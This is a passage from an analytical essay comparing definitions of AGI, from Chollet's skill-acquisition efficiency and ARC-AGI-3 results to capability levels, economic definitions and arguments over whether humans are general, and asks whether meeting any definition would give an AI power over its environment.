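Priors are how much of the solution the system starts with, and experience is how much relevant new information it receives while practising. Chollet measures both against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Difficulty is the share of that program the system can't get from its starting knowledge plus the simplest behaviour that worked during practice. He then weights each task by its value and takes the average.

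Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with a tenth of the solution. The first needs 0.4 of experience, so its intelligence score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9, so its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent, although both end up equally skilled.

A system that started with the whole solution to a task would score zero on Chollet's measure, because the task would not be difficult for it. A machine that came with complete instructions for running every mine, farm and power station would have no intelligence at those tasks by this measure, but it would have a lot of power if someone connected it to the equipment. Conversely, Franklin's sailors may have learned as efficiently as the Netsilik, but they died because they lacked knowledge the Netsilik already had. If Boyd and his colleagues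 are right about culture, Chollet's measure leaves out the main source of the human advantage, the stock of knowledge people start with.

Chollet mentions that a definition could also count the energy and time a system uses, or the risks it takes while learning. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a version that divides the skill gained by the total resources used (data, energy, development and time), then multiplies the result by how well the system maintains the conditions for its own existence. An AI system that relies on people for chips and electricity would presumably score low on that last factor. This version comes closer to measuring what a species needs to keep its power.

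### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which bases its tests on Chollet's idea, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. The gap in scores was wider on the model's "low" reasoning setting, at 17.5% against 98.0%.

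The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the one the benchmark supports. That is reasonable for comparing different companies' models, since every model gets the same setup. The higher figure seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, and now publishes both scores.

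With the more generous setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested around 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Leaving out the people who failed makes that baseline harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

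But Chollet's formula also counts what a system knew beforehand, which a count of actions leaves out. Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it was fashionable, makes a similar complaint in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do.

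ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The test also no longer separates the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, but by late November it listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to go together. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision,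 hearing and speed.

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. This kind of weakness can matter a great deal in practice, as it did when Luna forgot its own shop policy.

An average can hide such a zero. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth averages 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% in everything. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, deals with this by using a family of averages:

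M(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here, s is the score for each ability. When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower M(p) more. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Type of average | 90% in all ten abilities | 100% in nine, 0% in one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 90% | 90% |
| p = 0.5 | 90% | 81% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 90% | 25% |
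| Harmonic (p = −1) | 90% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 90% | About 38% |

On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (Fourati's figure for its ordinary average) to 24%. The correction is sensible, but the exact numbers are not very reliable, because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. If that number were 1% instead, the second system in the table would score about 56%, although the system itself would be almost the same.

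Fourati also points out that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to what versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. That may be a coincidence. Astra has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but if it still had a zero for storing memories, it could score at most about 38% on Fourati's measure.

How heavily to penalise a score of zero depends on whether something else can make up for it. A forgetful professor, for example, can keep a diary or hire a secretary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs in the company's coding tool, Codex. So the memory score, like the ARC-AGI-3 score, depends on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the system.

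Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised know-how that earns money, and call their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system with full marks would be like one well-educated adult without hands. A well-educated adult doesn't have the human advantage on her own, but shares in it because she lives among millions of other people and their machines. Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also begins with a list of human cognitive abilities for an AI system to match.

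### Paid work and levels of performance

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This comes closer to describing power over the environment, because farming, mining and building are all economically valuable. But "most" could leave out jobs that the others depend on. Suppose desk work accounted for 60% of all pay. A system that was better than people at every desk job and useless at everything else would meet the definition but would still need people to repair its power supply.

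Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on institutions, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold could therefore move without any change in the AI. If governments began to pay parents for looking after their own children, an AI that couldn't look after children would be able to do a smaller share of economically valuable work than before.

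In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Earning that much requires customers, contracts and courts, so this definition depends on institutions more than the others do. But the profit and much of the power that came with it would go to OpenAI and its investors.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems instead of drawing a single line. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the grades:

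| Level | Standard of performance |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | The 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | The 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | The 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. The language models of 2024 reached only the first general level because their abilities were uneven. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude and propose five grades of generality.

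*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues don't require a system to be deployed, because laws or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use. They don't require physical tasks either. This separates capability from power, so a system could reach the highest level while confined to a sealed laboratory. The levels also compare an AI system with individuals rather than groups, and even von Neumann couldn't have built an atomic bomb alone.

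### Whether people are general at all

Most of these definitions take people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject that in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are good at the kinds of task that mattered for their survival and can't perceive how much lies outside that range. For example, Magnus Carlsen is brilliant at chess by human standards but plays far worse than an ordinary chess program.

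Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Chollet agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues about the limits of human intelligence. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points but much worse at finding the longest, and they can barely handle four-dimensional puzzles. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, though her body evolved for the savannah, but she would not survive long on Venus. The disagreement is mainly about the word "general", which Chollet applies to this range in a limited sense and Goldfeder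 and colleagues reject as a contradiction.

Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. This includes physical work, and they criticise Hassabis for leaving out skills such as walking. A system that met their definition would therefore be close to having the human advantage once it had machines and materials. But the definition depends on somebody deciding what is important. It also has much the same problem they find in OpenAI's definition, that nobody could ever finish testing a system against it, although they would measure how quickly a system learns instead of how many tasks it can already do.

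They also argue that specialised systems usually outperform general ones, because a system that covers everything has fewer resources for each task. If so, a large collection of narrow systems could gain the human advantage without any of them being AGI. Human societies already divide work this way, since nobody can do every job.

### Building culture and institutions into the definition

Bakshi goes furthest in the other direction, with 23 requirements for general intelligence. They include a body, social intelligence, cultural transmission, and the ability to take part in institutions and deal with others who have private information and their own interests, as well as grounding and causal reasoning. Bakshi drew up 30 candidates from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and merged those that overlapped. Each remaining requirement must be necessary for any general intelligence and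 have support from at least two fields. Bakshi examines six of them in depth and treats the other 17 as candidates for further study.

Bakshi thinks larger models alone won't be enough because progress on one requirement doesn't bring progress on the rest. For example, a system might be excellent at working out causes but unable to pass on what it learned, and a group of systems might pass on everything they learned but have no way to settle a dispute.

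A system that met the whole list would probably have the human advantage or soon acquire it, because the list contains nearly everything that researchers have proposed as a source of that advantage. But this makes the conclusion almost true by definition, as it was when Yudkowsky defined intelligence as the ability to steer the world. Adding more to a definition makes it safer to say that AGI would be powerful, but harder to show that anyone has built it.

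Bakshi also has to show that these things are necessary, with humans as the only example. Today's models prove theorems without institutions of their own. One could reply that they borrow culture from their training text and institutions from the companies that run them. But if borrowing counts, Astra may already meet several of the social requirements. Ruling it out would mean that individual people don't meet them either, because everyone borrows a language and a legal system from earlier generations.

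### Whether the term has a fixed meaning

Majumdar (*The Relativity of AGI*, 2026) argues that nobody can call a system general without first specifying a mix of tasks and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of desk tasks and 10% of physical ones. If 95% of the tasks are desk tasks, it succeeds at about 95% overall. If only 60% are, it succeeds at about 63%. If AGI requires 90% success, the system qualifies only with the first mix.

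Majumdar proves that even a tiny change in the mix can make a system fail, and that no algorithm can correctly decide every case. These results rule out a definition that holds for all purposes, but a definition can still be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, specify exactly which abilities they mean.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) focuses more on who chooses the definition. That choice determines when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect its share price, contracts and the rules it must follow. The paper tests the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels, psychological tests or learning efficiency. There was too little evidence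 to apply the economic definition. One person did all the scoring, so someone else might reach different verdicts.

In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median expert expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the forecast for full automation of labour reached even odds only in 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not how quickly employers would adopt it, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by their wording.

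Some people would rather give up the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes that case to researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while Brockman was announcing the AGI era.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

By the loosest definition, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that it arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He separates generality from skill, so the early models count as general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is too narrow to count despite being superhuman at arithmetic. If he is right, AGI doesn't by itself give a system the human advantage over the environment, because those models existed for years without reshaping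 any landscape.

The evidence that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition is incomplete. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But the company compares Astra only with other models, so these figures can't show that it outperforms humans, and none of the tests involves physical work. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, also beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. An argument that Astra started a new era because of its scores should therefore also consider Fable.

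AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It found that no test was generally accepted and that some had never been run on Astra. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence about earlier GPT models. In another test, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which would require a very capable robot.

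The same comparison separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model generated the company's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and that it then used Astra to formalise and check the proof. The difference between the two systems is relevant to whether Astra is AGI, but it matters less for power, since a company that owns both can use them together.

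Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was very confident that Astra had trivial weaknesses an eight-year-old could expose. Even rare mistakes could matter in a job that repeats the same tasks, such as running a water treatment plant, where a person who got 3% of tasks wrong would soon be dismissed. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five tasks in a row right only 86% of the time.

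### What disputes about AGI's effects turn on

The definitions differ most on things that a single mind doesn't have by itself.

| Definition | Physical skills | Working with others | Property, legal standing and authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | Only the actions an environment allows | Only if an environment contains other agents | Not counted |
| ARC Prize | Part of "any skill", but not tested | Part of "any skill", but not tested | Not counted |
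| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out | Understanding other people's thoughts | Not counted |
| Morris and colleagues | Not required | Only as a cognitive task | Deliberately left out |
| OpenAI's charter | If they are economically valuable | If it is economically valuable | Not counted directly |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | If they are important | If it is important | Not counted |
| Bakshi | Required | Required | Must be able to take part in institutions |

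None of these definitions requires a system to own anything or have authority over anyone. This is reasonable, because ownership and authority depend on how people behave as well as on the system. But it means that knowing a system is AGI isn't enough to infer that it controls even a bank account.

Many arguments about AGI skip that step or fill it in with an assumption. For example, Binder's forecast that physical output could double about every year assumes an AGI that can do all remote work and soon masters robots. Someone who uses the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues could agree that AGI was close and still reject the forecast, because that definition doesn't require an AGI to be able to use robots. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both definitions and reply that banks, regulators and employers would still decide how much the system was allowed to do. All of them might agree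 on every test result and disagree only about what happens afterwards.

People can also easily change definitions halfway through an argument. Suppose someone says that Astra is AGI, that AGI will double physical output every year, and that Astra will therefore do so. The first statement is true only if AGI is defined roughly as Agüera y Arcas defines it, but the second assumes that AGI means machines that can do nearly all physical work. Someone making the gorilla argument could make the same mistake with the word "intelligence".

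Carlsmith avoids much of this trouble by naming particular abilities instead of using a general label. A description could also include what the system has access to and what it still needs from people, such as "an AI that can do every desk job, can spend £5,000 a day and depends on human electricians". This is clumsy, but people who disagree about whether the system is AGI can still use it to work out what the system could do.
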